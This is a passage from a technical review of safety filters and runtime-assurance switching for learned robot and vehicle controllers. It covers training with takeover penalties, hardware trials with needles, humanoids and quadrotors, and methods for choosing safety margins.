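Later studies also found that filtering can help training, but they don't establish how much the filter itself contributes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy for a drifting car learned faster and earned more reward on average with a filter than without one, and the filter made fewer corrections as training went on. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers that also decide how long to wait before their next command. Removing the filter from training cut their best efficiency score by a factor of 1.45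 on a pendulum, 1.84 on a cart-pole and 1.27 on a quadrotor. That test also removed the penalty for interventions, so it can't separate the two effects.

### Dependence on the filter

The right-hand column of the quadrotor table shows that a policy can do well behind a filter without having learned to be safe. With a weight of 1, the return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the researchers removed the filter. The policy's failure to learn safety doesn't reduce performance while the filter stays on, but it makes the system completely reliant on the filter.

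Hamilton and colleagues studied this dependence with 880 task policies, using ten seeds per setting and 100 test episodes per policy. They compared filters that switch to a backup with filters that correct the action, and each filter either used a precomputed safe set or simulated the backup. The table shows how often policies trained with PPO docked the spacecraft. "On" and "off" indicate whether the filter was active during the final test.

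| Task and filter | No penalty, on | No penalty, off | Penalty, on | Penalty, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switching, precomputed set | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| 2D, switching, simulated backup | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| 2D, correcting, precomputed set | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| 2D, correcting, simulated backup | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |
| 3D, switching, precomputed set | 60% | 55% | 94% | 93% |
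| 3D, switching, simulated backup | 50% | 44% | 89% | 92% |
| 3D, correcting, precomputed set | 68% | 54% | 89% | 89% |
| 3D, correcting, simulated backup | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with a switching filter that uses a precomputed set, because policies trained this way worked well without the filter. They suggest that the policy gathers more varied experience because this filter intervenes only at the last moment, while a correcting filter keeps steering the policy away from the boundary.

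That recommendation suits engineers who want to remove the filter after training. Under split control the filter stays on, so the "on" columns matter more. In those columns, the correcting filters did best in two dimensions, while switching had a small lead among the penalised policies in three dimensions.

Small differences in this table mean little. For each comparison, the researchers trained a separate group of policies without a filter, penalising them only for violations. In two dimensions, the success of these groups ranged from 68% to 93%, a variation the filter did not cause. Only the largest contrasts, such as 96% against 23%, clearly exceed that variation.

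A high success rate also didn't guarantee safe flight. In seven of the eight rows, the unpenalised policies had average returns between −10 and −36 even with the filter on. Only the speeding penalty in the reward is large enough to explain this, so most of the filters apparently didn't always enforce the speed limit. The penalised policies averaged about 2 in every row except the last.

Performance after training also depends on which action the algorithm records when the filter intervenes. When Hamilton and colleagues recorded the filter's action as if the policy had chosen it, policies trained with PPO docked in at most 3% of episodes. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, and the filter's actions are not. Krasowski and colleagues advise recording the filter's action only with algorithms that can learn from another controller's actions.

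### Penalising takeovers

Penalizing the task policy for proposing actions that the filter changes gives it an incentive to brake by itself instead of leaving it to the backup. In theory the penalty doesn't reduce task performance, because the best safe policy never proposes an action that a perfect filter would change, and so is never penalized. During training, however, the policy explores by varying its actions at random, so some of its proposals cross the limit by accident and are penalized.

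For example, a filter might cap a vehicle's speed at 10 m/s, where the vehicle earns one point per step for each m/s. The policy aims for a speed m and proposes speeds uniformly within 1 m/s of it. Each correction deducts p points. Raising m slightly makes the vehicle faster only when the proposal is below the cap, which happens on a fraction (11 − m)/2 of steps. It also adds an average penalty of p/2 points per step for each extra m/s. The gain and the added penalty balance at m = 11 − p, for p up to 2.

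| Penalty per correction | Target speed | Steps corrected | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 m/s or more | 100% | 10.00 m/s |
| 0.5 | 10.5 m/s | 75% | 9.94 m/s |
| 1 | 10 m/s | 50% | 9.75 m/s |
| 2 | 9 m/s | 0% | 9.00 m/s |

Without a penalty, the vehicle drives at exactly the cap, but would exceed it if someone removed the filter. With a penalty of 2, the filter never has to correct the vehicle, which drives 10% slower. If the random variation shrinks to zero during training, the best target is 10 m/s for any positive penalty, and the loss disappears.

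The quadrotor results of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show the same pattern. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 lowered the return with the filter from 214.1 to 202.4 and raised the return without it from 31.2 to 202.3. The motion also became smoother. Even the heavily penalised policies broke the limits without the filter, so a penalty doesn't make the filter safe to remove.

Moderate penalties helped in the other studies too. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, a constant penalty for each intervention gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. The penalised policies also beat the average of the unfiltered baselines. In three-dimensional docking, three of the filters left the task possible, and with these filters on, the penalty raised success by 21 to 39 percentage points.

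A penalty can be useful without eliminating interventions. In two-dimensional docking with a precomputed set, it cut takeovers by the switching filter from 242 per episode to about one. The correcting filter still intervened on 199 steps per episode, but the penalty for this totaled only 0.2 points, compared with 1 point for docking. Those episodes were shorter on average (512 steps against 710) and ended in docking slightly more often. Eliminating the corrections might have made the spacecraft slower without making it safer.

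The form of the penalty should suit the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalizing the squared size of each correction, which reflects how far the policy's proposal was from an acceptable one. With a hard switch to the backup, the correction can be large even when the proposal was nearly acceptable. If the backup brakes at 4 m/s², for example, the correction to a proposal to hold speed is 4 m/s² whether the proposal would take the vehicle 10 cm or 5 m past the boundary. A constant penalty, or one based on the predicted distance past the boundary, avoids relying on the size of the correction.

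The policy can also learn why a proposal was bad from simulated outcomes. According to Hamilton and colleagues, each takeover in Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture produces two training records. One contains the backup's action and its real result, and the other contains the rejected proposal and a model's prediction of its result. This lets the policy learn about an unsafe action without carrying it out. Hamilton and colleagues left this method for future work, so their study doesn't show whether it works better than a penalty.

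Both kinds of training also teach the policy the filter's mistakes. A policy penalised for trying the four-step route learns to take the eight-step one, and it may keep doing so after engineers correct the filter. Whenever engineers enlarge the certified set, they should therefore retrain the task policy, letting it explore the newly permitted states, before they measure the gain in performance.

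## What has been measured on hardware

Most of the results so far come from simulations, where the filter usually has the machine's exact state and every command takes effect at once. On a physical machine, measurements are noisy and movements lag behind commands. Engineers widen the safety margins to allow for this, so a filter can reduce performance more on hardware than in simulation.

### What a physical machine adds

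A safety margin can take up most of a machine's working space. In *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation*, Ho, MacLachlan and Riviere (2026) tested a filter that keeps a needle from touching the edge of a hole. A centred needle has 355 micrometres (µm) of clearance on every side. The filter reserves 200 µm of this for errors in moving the needle and in locating the needle and hole. The needle can then move only 155 µm in each direction, which gives it 19% of the area it could reach without touching the edge.

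Delay limits how quickly a machine may approach the boundary. Ho and colleagues' robot reacts late, so its needle would oscillate at the boundary if the filter let it approach too fast. They therefore allow the remaining distance to shrink by at most 5% per millisecond.

Tracking error is the difference between the commanded and the actual position. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, measured it on a robot whose filter has to keep a tool at least 50 mm from an obstacle. The commanded position never came closer than 50.00 mm, but the arm reached 49.04 mm. Tracking error used less than 1 mm of the margin, leaving the rest for errors in the robot's map, which comes from its head camera.

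Gaps in sensing make some safe space unusable. Agrawal and Panagou describe gatekeeper, which checks its candidate paths against the space that the onboard sensors have shown to be safe. A path through free space that the sensors have not yet covered fails this check.

Uncertainty about the surroundings has a similar effect. In *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (2022), a quadrotor follows a ground vehicle. The quadrotor can accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² along each horizontal axis. In the safety controller's model, the vehicle can accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s² in the worst direction. Matching that would take 24% of the quadrotor's maximum acceleration, so the safety controller must keep that much in reserve even when the vehicle drives steadily.

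In some of the hardware studies below, a filter corrects the action, while in others a separate backup controller takes over, so the studies' intervention rates are not directly comparable.

### Holding a needle through a small hole

Ho and colleagues based their task on an eye surgery in which the surgeon inserts a needle into a retinal vein. Participants held a robotic handle and tried to keep the needle's tip on a target for five and a half minutes, watching it through a microscope. About 20 mm behind the tip, the needle passed through a hole that represented the opening in the eye and was outside the microscope's view. Touching the edge of the hole counted as a safety violation.

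Motors in the handle can tilt the needle and shift it by a few millimetres. The participant acts as the task policy, and the filter corrects the needle's position without a separate backup controller.

Four novices completed two trials in each of four conditions. The tip error below is the root-mean-square distance from the target, leaving out the first 30 seconds of each trial.

| Condition | Tip error | Time in contact with the edge | Longest contact |
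|---|---|---|---|
| Robot switched off | 363 µm | 38.7% | 95 s |
| Tremor reduction only | 473 µm | 72.0% | 217 s |
| Safety filter only | 1,112 µm | 0.2% | 0.9 s |
| Safety filter and guidance | 380 µm | 0.3% | 0.4 s |

The safety filter nearly eliminated contact but tripled the error. Guidance, which also steers the tip towards the target, reduced the error to 380 µm with almost the same contact time. About 730 µm of the error under the safety filter alone was therefore avoidable with the same handle and safety limit.

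The guided condition is a better reference than the one with the robot switched off. Unaided participants touched the edge more than a third of the time, and their 363 µm figure excludes those periods because contact can bend the needle and make its calculated tip position unreliable.

Enforcing safety alone reduced accuracy so much because the safety rule requires only that the needle's shaft pass close to the centre of the hole. This restricts two of the needle's six directions of movement and rotation, so many positions satisfy the rule, and the filter selects the one that needs the least motor movement.

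If the hand drifts 0.5 mm to the right and takes the whole needle with it, the motors respond by tilting the needle about a point 40 mm behind the hole. Moving the shaft back 0.5 mm at the hole swings the tip, which is 20 mm past the hole, back 0.75 mm. The tip ends up 0.25 mm left of the target although the hand moved right. Ho and colleagues suggest that this reversal, known as the fulcrum effect, also made the needle harder for novices to control.

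Guidance can use any motion that the safety rule allows. In this example, shifting the whole needle 0.5 mm to the left would put both the shaft and the tip back in place, but it would require more motor movement.

Most of the error that remained with guidance came from the motors' limited travel. When safety and guidance together require more than half of that travel, the controller gradually weakens the guidance so it can still enforce the safety rule. The guidance was weakened 79% of the time. The tip error was 64 µm under full guidance and 486 µm under weakened guidance. A simulated handle with unlimited travel would not show this loss.

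The participants also practised without assistance first, which may have put the assisted conditions at a disadvantage. Ho and colleagues plan to repeat the comparison with fully trained operators.

### Operating one switch beside another

In the trials by Liu and colleagues, an operator with a virtual-reality headset controlled the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The task was to operate one of two electrical switches mounted side by side on a wall, using a tool on the robot's right wrist. The switches carried no current.

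This system's barrier filter corrects the operator's commands to keep the tool away from the other switch and the walls. If the tool is at the boundary and the operator keeps pushing towards the switch or a wall, a separate routine takes over, returns the arm to its starting pose and waits for the operator to recalibrate and resume.

The operator made six attempts from each of two standing positions. Each time, the operator first tried to work the chosen switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one.

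| Result | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen switch operated | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Attempts with an automatic return | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Control cycles with a modified command | 8.45% | 26.78% |
| Distance from starting pose to the other switch | 28.49 cm | 12.30 cm |
| Longest time the filter held the arm still | 8.74 s | 61.38 s |

The robot never operated the wrong switch or touched it by accident. Both failures came in the sixth attempt, when the operator chose the other switch as the target. The operator blamed the tool's limited reach. In the first failure, the filter was not changing any commands when the tool came closest to the switch, so the filter probably did not cause that failure.

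The operator deliberately provoked the filter in the second half of each attempt, so the percentages of modified commands don't measure unnecessary intervention. Corrections on the way to the chosen switch are more informative. The filter made none from the first position. From the second, it modified commands in 46, 583 and 4 cycles in three of the attempts before the tool came closest to its target. At the nominal 50 cycles a second, 583 cycles take about 12 seconds. In two of those attempts, the arm also returned to its starting pose before the closest approach.

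Liu and colleagues suggest that the second position caused more corrections because the tool started closer to the boundary. But standing further back can limit what the robot can reach. At one position they considered, the arm's starting pose was 4.92 cm from the other switch, inside the 5 cm limit, so an automatic return produced no visible retreat. Moving the robot back about 18.6 cm fixed this but put the left switch out of reach.

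The longest hold began when the tool moved past the edge of the box that represents the other switch in the robot's map. The filter's geometry check could not handle that position, so the filter stopped the arm. The stopped arm stayed in that position and the hold had no time limit, so the check failed again in each of 3,069 cycles until the operator requested a manual return. The operator worked the chosen switch in that attempt, so a success rate alone would not show the lost minute.

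Holds this long were rare; 148 of the 158 lasted no more than two cycles. The 8.74-second hold instead came from a disagreement between the filter's simplified safety condition and the exact check that follows it. Slow optimisation caused neither long hold, as the solver took about 0.5 ms on average and was not running during either.

Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the robot pressed a button with its finger. Without a filter, it pressed the button in all nine runs but made forbidden contact in four. With the full filter, it completed all nine safely and without holds. The simulated filter was given exact geometry and the part of the hand that was allowed to touch the button, while the hardware version relied on camera measurements and allowed contact with the whole target switch.

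In another simulated test, an outdated map reduced performance without causing a collision. After the researchers rotated the panel by 5° without updating the filter's map, the robot went through all the steps of the task but never pressed the button. It tolerated a sideways shift of 30 mm.

### Quadrotor flights

*Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan, 2022) reports a flight with two 700 g quadrotors. Its filter extends Abate and Coogan's earlier method for systems with disturbances. At each update, the filter computes a region containing every state the pair could reach over the next second under the backup controller, then corrects the commands so that this region keeps leading back to a known safe set.

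The backup controller steers the aircraft towards a separation of 1 m horizontally and 1 m vertically. It is mainly there to prove that an escape exists, and takes control only if the filter can't find a permitted correction.

During the flight, the main controller ordered both quadrotors to the same point. The filter ran 100 times a second on onboard computers and kept them apart. Each update usually took 2.5–3.0 ms, partly because the filter checked only nine moments along the backup's path and concentrated them around the moment that had mattered most in the previous update.

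No safe controller could have carried out that order, so the flight shows that the calculation is fast enough but says little about avoidable loss. The filter's settings suggest that such a loss could be considerable in other tasks. If h is the safety value that the filter must keep above zero, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −100h³

The largest value of h during the flight was about 0.03. Under this rule, h takes at least 44 seconds to fall from 0.03 to 0.01. Two aircraft with a good reason to fly closer together would have to wait that long to use two-thirds of their margin, as measured by h.

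The filter in this flight also allowed for almost no wind. Its bound on horizontal disturbance was 5 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², which on a 700 g aircraft is a force equal to the weight of about 0.04 mg. Realistic gusts would require a much larger bound, so the filter would have to intervene earlier.

*Control Barrier Function Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Dual Relative Degree* (2025) describes another flight with a correcting filter. A quadrotor followed a target that moved 1 m to either side of a central point every five seconds. It tracked the target well until the target crossed a virtual fence, where the filter held the quadrotor back. This interruption was also necessary, because following the target farther would have broken the safety rule.

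The gatekeeper flights by Agrawal and colleagues used a separate backup controller. The section on takeover tests reports the share of time the task policy was in control, but those figures come from simulated robots and cars, not from these flights.

In earlier quadrotor tests, Fisac and colleagues studied disturbance learning and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied multi-step filtering, but neither group reported how much task performance was lost to the filter.

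### Wheeled and legged robots with a separate backup

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* includes a drive with a physical Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled robot, but all its measurements come from simulation. The task policy is a learned controller with a top speed of 1 m/s. The backup follows the path with a simple geometric rule at no more than 0.5 m/s. It takes over when the robot's position or heading leaves the region from which the backup can recover, and keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time found in the safety analysis.

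The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. Each controller drove each track 30 times in simulation. The last row shows a standard controller that adjusts its speed to bends and obstacles.

| Controller | Speed, square track | Largest deviation, square track | Speed, curved track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m | 0.544 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m | 0.498 m/s |
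| Both, with takeovers | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m | 0.543 m/s |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit | 0.949 m/s | 0.734 m | 0.995 m/s |

The combined system kept nearly all of the learned controller's speed on the curved track, but on the square track it was hardly faster than the backup alone. The minimum hold time probably explains much of the slowdown there. During the 12.45-second hold, the backup can cover up to 6.2 m, and the straight sections are only 7.5 to 10 m long. If every corner triggers a takeover, the learned controller gets control back only a few metres before the next corner.

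Some of the lost speed was necessary, because the learned controller broke the 1 m limit on the square track. But the standard controller drove nearly twice as fast as the combined system and stayed within the limit in all 30 runs. Although it lacks a comparable proof of stability, its result suggests that a faster backup is worth analysing.

For the physical test, the researchers installed the combined system on the robot with a deliberately undertrained learned controller. They published a video of the drive but no speeds, deviations or takeover counts, so the performance losses seen in simulation still need checking on the real robot.

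Legged robots have produced clearer comparisons of speed and safety. Agile But Safe, a 2024 system for fast walking and running among obstacles, pairs a fast task policy with a recovery policy. A neural network estimates whether the robot can reach its goal without a collision. When the estimate is too unfavorable, the recovery policy takes over and uses the same network to choose its movements. The researchers trained both policies and the network in simulation, then ran them on a robot with onboard sensors.

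*Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025) compares this system with a successor designed to adapt to unknown physical conditions, such as slippery floors and loads of up to 8 kg. In real-world tests, the successor was 19.8% faster and had a collision rate 2.36 times lower. Better adaptation therefore improved both speed and safety, which changing the takeover threshold alone would rarely do.

These ratios don't show the absolute risk. A drop from 33 collisions to 14 gives a ratio of 2.36 whether it happens over 100 runs or 1,000. The comparison is also between two complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the extra speed came from fewer or shorter takeovers and how much from a task policy that moves better on slippery ground.

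Takeovers can also protect a robot while it learns on hardware. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* describes a legged robot that switches between a learning policy and a recovery policy to avoid falls throughout training. Assessing the performance lost to these takeovers would require measuring both the training time spent in recovery and the final walking speed.

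### Gaps in the hardware evidence

The table lists how much comparable evidence four of these studies provide.

| Study | Intervention | Reported hardware tests | Tests without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Correction | Eight trials per condition | Eight with the robot off |
| Liu and colleagues | Correction, then a separate return routine | 12 attempts | None |
| Llanes and colleagues | Correction, with the backup in reserve | One flight | None |
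| *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* | Takeover by a backup | A video | None |

Samples this small can miss serious risks. Even if the chance of operating the wrong switch were 22% per attempt, about one in 20 runs of 12 attempts would have no such error. In the needle study, the safety filter alone increased the error for all four participants. If the filter made no difference, all four would get worse by chance one time in 16. The average error tripled, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but results from four novices can't show how much accuracy a trained surgeon would lose.

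Tests without a filter are rare partly because they can destroy the robot, but the risk is acceptable in some tasks. The humanoid's switches carried no current, so a few attempts without the filter, at low speed and with padding over the second switch, could have shown how much time the corrections added. The surgical-robot test of Recovery RL did include an unconstrained learner.

None of the four studies in the table counts unnecessary interventions. Replaying recorded movements can help count them, but it can't show whether a robot would stall. Liu and colleagues replayed their logs to reproduce the 61-second hold. The same logs contain 633 modified cycles from before the tool came closest to the chosen switch. Checking the operator's original commands in those cycles against an accurately measured map would show how many would have brought the tool too close to the other switch.

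## How to choose the safety margin

Every filter has a setting that makes it more or less cautious, such as a buffer in metres, a threshold on a risk score or an allowed miss rate. The repairs in the earlier sections reduce the performance lost at a given level of safety, but the engineer still has to choose that level. The right choice depends on how bad a failure would be.

### Sweeping the margin

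Suppose engineers test the vehicle in the fog with five different buffers. They count crashes separately, so the return doesn't include crash damage.

| Buffer | Return per run | Crashes per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 87 | 60 |
| 2 m | 90 | 20 |
| 5 m | 86 | 5 |
| 7 m | 79 | 4 |
| 10 m | 78 | 3 |

The first step is to discard every setting that another setting beats on both return and safety. This removes the 0 m buffer, because a 2 m buffer leads to fewer crashes and, since a crash ends the run early, a higher return. The other four settings form the Pareto frontier, where a safer setting always has a lower return.

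The best buffer depends on how much damage a crash does. Widening the buffer from 2 m to 5 m loses 4 points per run and prevents 15 crashes per 1,000 runs, or about 267 points lost per crash prevented. Widening it from 5 m to 10 m loses another 8 points per run and prevents only two more crashes per 1,000 runs, or 4,000 points lost per crash prevented. If a crash does 1,000 points of damage, 5 m is the best choice.

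Choosing a penalty per crash and capping the crash rate can lead to different safety margins. The 7 m buffer is not the best choice at any penalty. Even at 4,000 points per crash, it scores 63 after penalties are subtracted, while the 5 m and 10 m buffers both score 66. But it is the best choice for an operator who may not exceed 4 crashes per 1,000 runs.

*SafeMind* (2026) includes a small sweep of this kind for a four-legged robot. Raising a caution setting from 0.5 to 5 reduced safety violations from 1.82% to 0.41% but increased the average tracking error from 2.4 to 3.3 cm. The paper identifies a "knee" at about 3, beyond which extra caution brings little benefit. Each violation avoided adds about seven times as much tracking error between 3 and 5 as between 0.5 and 1.5. A setting above the knee may still be worthwhile if a violation could injure someone.

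*Layered Safety* (2026) chooses between collision-avoidance filters using a weighted sum of two scores, one for control effort and one for the smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre. The weights determine how much extra control effort a larger margin is worth, which is hard to justify because a larger margin doesn't always make a crash less likely. If passing an obstacle at 1 m is already safe, a filter that passes at 2 m scores higher on margin without preventing any more crashes.

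Crashes are hard to measure at the strict end of the curve because they are rare. Reliably distinguishing 5 crashes per 1,000 runs from 3 per 1,000 takes roughly 16,000 runs at each setting. Engineers should also test the chosen setting on fresh runs, since its results in the sweep may have been partly luck. In the maze study, Mootz and colleagues fixed all models and settings before generating their last 1,000 episodes, which they used for calibration and testing.

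### Comparing whole curves

Comparing two filters at one setting can mislead because the same setting can make one filter more cautious than the other. Even when their miss rates are equal, which filter performs better can depend on the rate. In the maze, the safety latent did much better at strict miss rates but very slightly worse at 20%, so a designer who tested only at 20% would see no reason to train a separate safety encoder.

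The planner latent and the jointly trained latent also switch ranks at a miss rate between 0.5% and 1%, but that change means little. At a 2% miss rate, their refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points, while the planner latent's rate varied from 26% to 34% across the middle 80% of calibration draws.

The definition of failure can also change a ranking. In the battery-recycling tests, Cao and colleagues found that counting a hazard at 50 mm from the terminals instead of 20 mm reversed the apparent order of two distance rules.

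In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) compared two takeover rules across their full ranges of settings. A simulated six-rotor drone had to follow a path inside a box of permitted airspace. Without the backup, random wind pushed the drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights. The backup shut off the rotors and opened a parachute, so each takeover ended the mission.

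The simpler rule opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a set distance of the edge. The other rule was a learned formula that also used the drone's velocity and the wind. Lazarus and colleagues varied the distance in the first rule and the penalty for a takeover in the second, then plotted how often the parachute opened against how often the drone stayed inside. The learned rule did better across the whole curve. A plausible reason is that a distance rule treats a drone flying away from the edge the same as one flying towards it.

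If two filters' curves cross, neither filter is better overall, and the engineer should compare them near the application's acceptable failure rate. A few measured points may not be enough for that comparison. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of cruise control, compares safety with intervention rates, jerk and the size of corrections, but cautions that its partial results don't establish the full frontier. *AnySafe* (2025) tests two calibration levels by replaying 15 recorded movements through a filter. The stricter level kept the robot farther from the forbidden region, but the replays don't show how many tasks the robot would have failed to finish.

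### When a takeover is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single takeover. Let p_T be the chance of failure if the task policy keeps control and p_B the chance if the backup takes over. Let R_T and R_B be the expected returns in the two cases, leaving out the harm from a failure, and let H be that harm in the same units. The two choices are then worth

task policy: R_T − p_T × H

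backup: R_B − p_B × H

The backup should take over when its value is higher, which means when

(p_T − p_B) × H > R_T − R_B

The left side is the expected harm avoided, and the right side is the return lost.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a crash and 10 for a takeover. If the chance of a crash is 2% under the task policy and 0.1% under the backup, a takeover reduces the expected crash penalty by 19 points, so it is worth making. A takeover is worthwhile only when the task policy's risk is above 1.1%. If braking carries a 1.5% crash risk because of traffic behind, that threshold rises to 2.5%, and the task policy should keep control because its risk is only 2%.

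A better backup can justify earlier takeovers. If it steers around the obstacle and loses only 2 points, the threshold drops from 1.1% to 0.3%. An engineer who improves the backup should therefore choose the margin again.

The rule requires the actual probability that a particular action will lead to failure, which many monitors don't provide. A risk score of 0.4 need not mean a 40% chance of failure. A conformal miss rate can't be used either, because it measures the share of hazards that the filter accepts.

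The rule also treats each takeover as a single, final decision. Suppose the task policy returns to the same spot after every takeover, and the backup intervenes ten times before the road clears. Each takeover passes the test, but together they lose 100 points, whereas letting the task policy proceed once would have caused 20 points of expected harm.

The opposite mistake is to calculate p_T as if the filter could never intervene later. p_T should be the chance of failure if the task policy acts now and the filter can still intervene afterwards. Otherwise, a task policy that never brakes has a p_T of 1 even 100 m from the barrier, and the filter takes over needlessly early.

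Lazarus and colleagues handle both problems by training the takeover rule on whole flights. The penalty is 1 point for leaving the permitted airspace and α points for opening the parachute, so α is the takeover penalty as a fraction of the failure penalty. At first the rule opened the parachute in every episode, and changing the amount of random exploration didn't help. They concluded that the formula's random starting weights were probably the cause, so they estimated the starting weights from flights recorded with the distance rule.

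Sequential training still requires a penalty for failure. Some harms are not acceptable in exchange for any amount of return, especially when the people at risk gain nothing from it. A very large penalty also makes the answer sensitive to small errors in the estimated probability of failure. If the penalty is a million points, an error of 1 in 100,000 in that probability changes the expected penalty by 10 points, which is as much as the takeover loses in the example.

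### The price of one avoided hazard

The maze sweep can be used to calculate how many more safe actions are refused for each hazard avoided. Of every 1,000 logged actions, 168 were hazards and 832 were safe. Lowering the miss rate from 2% to 0.2% avoids about 3 hazards (168 × 0.018). On the safety latent, this raises the share of safe actions refused from 16.1% to 28.0%, which is 99 more refusals, or 33 per hazard avoided. On the planner latent, the same change adds about 305 refusals, or 101 per hazard avoided.

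Those averages don't show how steeply the performance loss rises. The next table gives the loss from each step separately, calculated from the refusal rates that Mootz and colleagues report.

| Change in miss rate | Hazards avoided per 1,000 actions | Price, safety latent | Price, planner latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 16.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10% to 5% | 8.4 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 5% to 2% | 5.0 | 7.8 | 18 |
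| 2% to 1% | 1.7 | 22 | 50 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 0.8 | 42 | 152 |
| 0.5% to 0.2% | 0.5 | 55 | 187 |

Suppose the operator would accept 30 extra refusals to avoid one hazard. Tightening the filter is then worthwhile down to a 1% miss rate on the safety latent, where it refuses 20.5% of safe actions, but only down to 2% on the planner latent, where it refuses 30.2%. The safety latent's better encoder therefore gives the operator both a lower miss rate and fewer refusals. An operator who fixed the miss rate before choosing the encoder would see only the drop in refusals.

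The actions in these data were random, which makes hazards unusually common. If a competent task policy proposed only 10 hazards per 1,000 actions and the refusal rates stayed the same, tightening from 2% to 0.2% on the safety latent would add about 650 refusals per hazard instead of 33. The refusal rates would probably change too, because a planner heads for the goal instead of pushing at random.

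The calculation also uses the nominal miss rates. Because each threshold must be one of the 598 held-out scores, the expected miss rates are slightly lower, at most 1.84% and 0.17%. With those values, the calculation gives about 35 for the safety latent. The threshold for 0.2% is the lowest score, so it depends on a single recorded hazard and can vary a lot between calibration sets.

Finally, the return lost per refused action varies. In the planner tests at the 2% level, the ball reached as many goals with the safety-latent filter as without any filter. Before using a value for this loss in the takeover rule, an engineer has to run the task at each level and measure how much return the extra refusals lose.

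### Learning the switching rule under a hard limit

A designer can rule out failure instead of assigning it a penalty, and then maximise some other quantity. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) defines the optimal switching rule as the one with the highest expected reward among all rules that have zero probability of ever failing. In the paper's main version, the system earns one point for every step it spends under the task policy.

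They show with a small example why a rule based on the recoverable set can fall short of this optimum. The task policy moves back and forth between two safe states. The backup can hold the system in the first state but would cause a failure from the second. The rule therefore never lets the task policy move, although it would stay safe forever. The vehicle at the railway crossing had the same problem.

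To find the optimal rule with ordinary reinforcement learning, Miller and colleagues replace the reward in every unsafe state with a penalty of

r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r_max is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of states. Rewards cannot be negative, and actions have no random effects. A fixed rule that ever reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps, because a rule that returns to an earlier state repeats the same loop forever. Even after discounting, the penalty then exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), the most that any run can earn. Unsafe rules therefore have negative totals, while safe rules have totals of at least zero, so the best rule is safe whenever a safe one exists.

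In the takeover rule, the harm H is now so large that no return can make up for it. With a million states and the study's discount factor of 0.995, the penalty would have over 2,000 digits. Miller and colleagues instead set n to the length of the longest episode. If that is 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485.

The proof covers the optimal rule, which training a neural network may not find. Miller and colleagues therefore tested the network after each of 20 training rounds and kept the best-performing version among those that stayed safe. They compared it with a rule that computes every state the system could reach under the task policy and switches if any is unsafe. The table gives results for the starting conditions used in training. Time to collision is the shortest value during the run.

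| Simulated task | Task policy use, learned | Task policy use, reachability | Time to collision, learned | Time to collision, reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 54% | 12% | 680 ms | 123 ms |
| Following a leader | 53% | 36% | 86 ms | 153 ms |
| Following, with obstacles | 53% | 78% | 194 ms | 32 ms |
| Aircraft in 3D | 89% | 65% | 639 ms | 506 ms |
| Four followers | 47% | 54% | 212 ms | 1 ms |

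The learned rule was better on both measures in cruise control and in 3D flight. In the other three tasks, whichever rule used the task policy more also came closer to a collision, so neither rule was better on both. Over 100 random trials per task, neither rule failed, and the learned rule again used the task policy more in the same three tasks and less in the other two. Miller and colleagues conclude that in those two tasks, training had found a safe rule but not the best one.

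The comparison doesn't show how the learned rule would perform against a good recoverable-set filter. Only the cruise-control version of the reachability rule used a recoverable set. The other versions checked for unsafe states within a limited time, and Miller and colleagues point out that this can trigger the backup too late. They also ran each rule at only one setting instead of testing a range of prediction times. The learned rule has a clearer advantage in speed, since it took 3–6 ms per decision and the reachability rule took up to 876 ms.

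Here too, how often the system uses the task policy is a poor measure of task performance. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the cruise-control system for staying near its target position instead, use of the task policy fell from 65% to 6%, but the average distance to the leader barely changed (11.6 against 12.3).

The group published a conference version, *Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reinforcement Learning*, in 2024. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) then extended the method to aircraft that must reach a target region as well as stay safe. Rules trained only to stay safe and use the task policy ran that policy 78%, 94% and 99% of the time in three tasks, but they stayed safe and reached the target in only 2%, 20% and 0% of episodes. Adding a penalty for missing the target raised success to 100% in all three tasks and lowered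 use of the task policy to 53%, 89% and 59%.

When a system must reach a goal eventually, there may be no optimal rule, because the system can always get a slightly higher return by delaying the goal longer. Zeitler and colleagues prove that a rule can still come as close to the upper limit on return as the designer likes.

### Zero failure or a stated probability

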